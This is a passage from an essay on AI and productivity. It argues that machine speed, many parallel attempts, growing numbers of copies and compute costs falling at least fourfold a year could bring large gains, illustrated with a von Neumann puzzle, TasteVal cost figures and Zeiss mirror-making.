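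The AI laboratories come closest to being such organisations. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI makes progress at one of them 1.7 times as fast, which suggests that the returns to more machine intelligence are substantial there. But the gain is small for a company that can run as many AI workers as its computers allow, which points to a bottleneck, probably the computing power needed for experiments. Diminishing returns to intelligence may still explain why AI hasn't transformed restaurant recommendations.

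### What speed and copies add

Smith thinks machines could bring huge gains in productivity even if their thinking never becomes much better than ours. Speed alone can make up for a lack of insight, as a story retold by Second Thoughts illustrates. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The easy way to work out how far the fly travels is to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly gave the answer at once. When the questioner assumed he knew the trick, he replied that he had used the harder method of adding up the infinite series of ever shorter trips.

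Machines can also make many attempts. In TasteVal, the average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing, and the average expert's attempt cost $9,123, including pay. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run the model 32 times and keep the best result. If one run in ten were outstanding, the 32 runs would have a 97% chance of including at least one. But someone has to recognise the best result, so this works better for a computer program with thorough tests than for a company's ten-year plan.

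The supply of copies can grow much faster than the supply of people. Smith notes that the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, whereas the owners of data centres can spend their profits building more. Each copy should also get cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and less than $1,000 in ten. Any small firm could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can pay for now, even if the best models had not improved.

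Smith illustrates what scale could do in a factory with the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody could write down how Zeiss does it, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. An AI that followed every sensor and every worker's movements might discover such tricks much faster, by suggesting small changes and keeping those that work. It would need to handle a lot of data quickly, but it wouldn't need to be a genius. However, if each trial takes a day, a production line can run only 365 trials a year.

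The benefit also depends on what competitors do with the same technology. Genewein and colleagues expect that cheaper AI would lead both attackers and defenders of computer systems to use far more of it, in which case neither side might gain. In medical research, by contrast, a cure is just as useful to patients even if a rival laboratory could also have found it.
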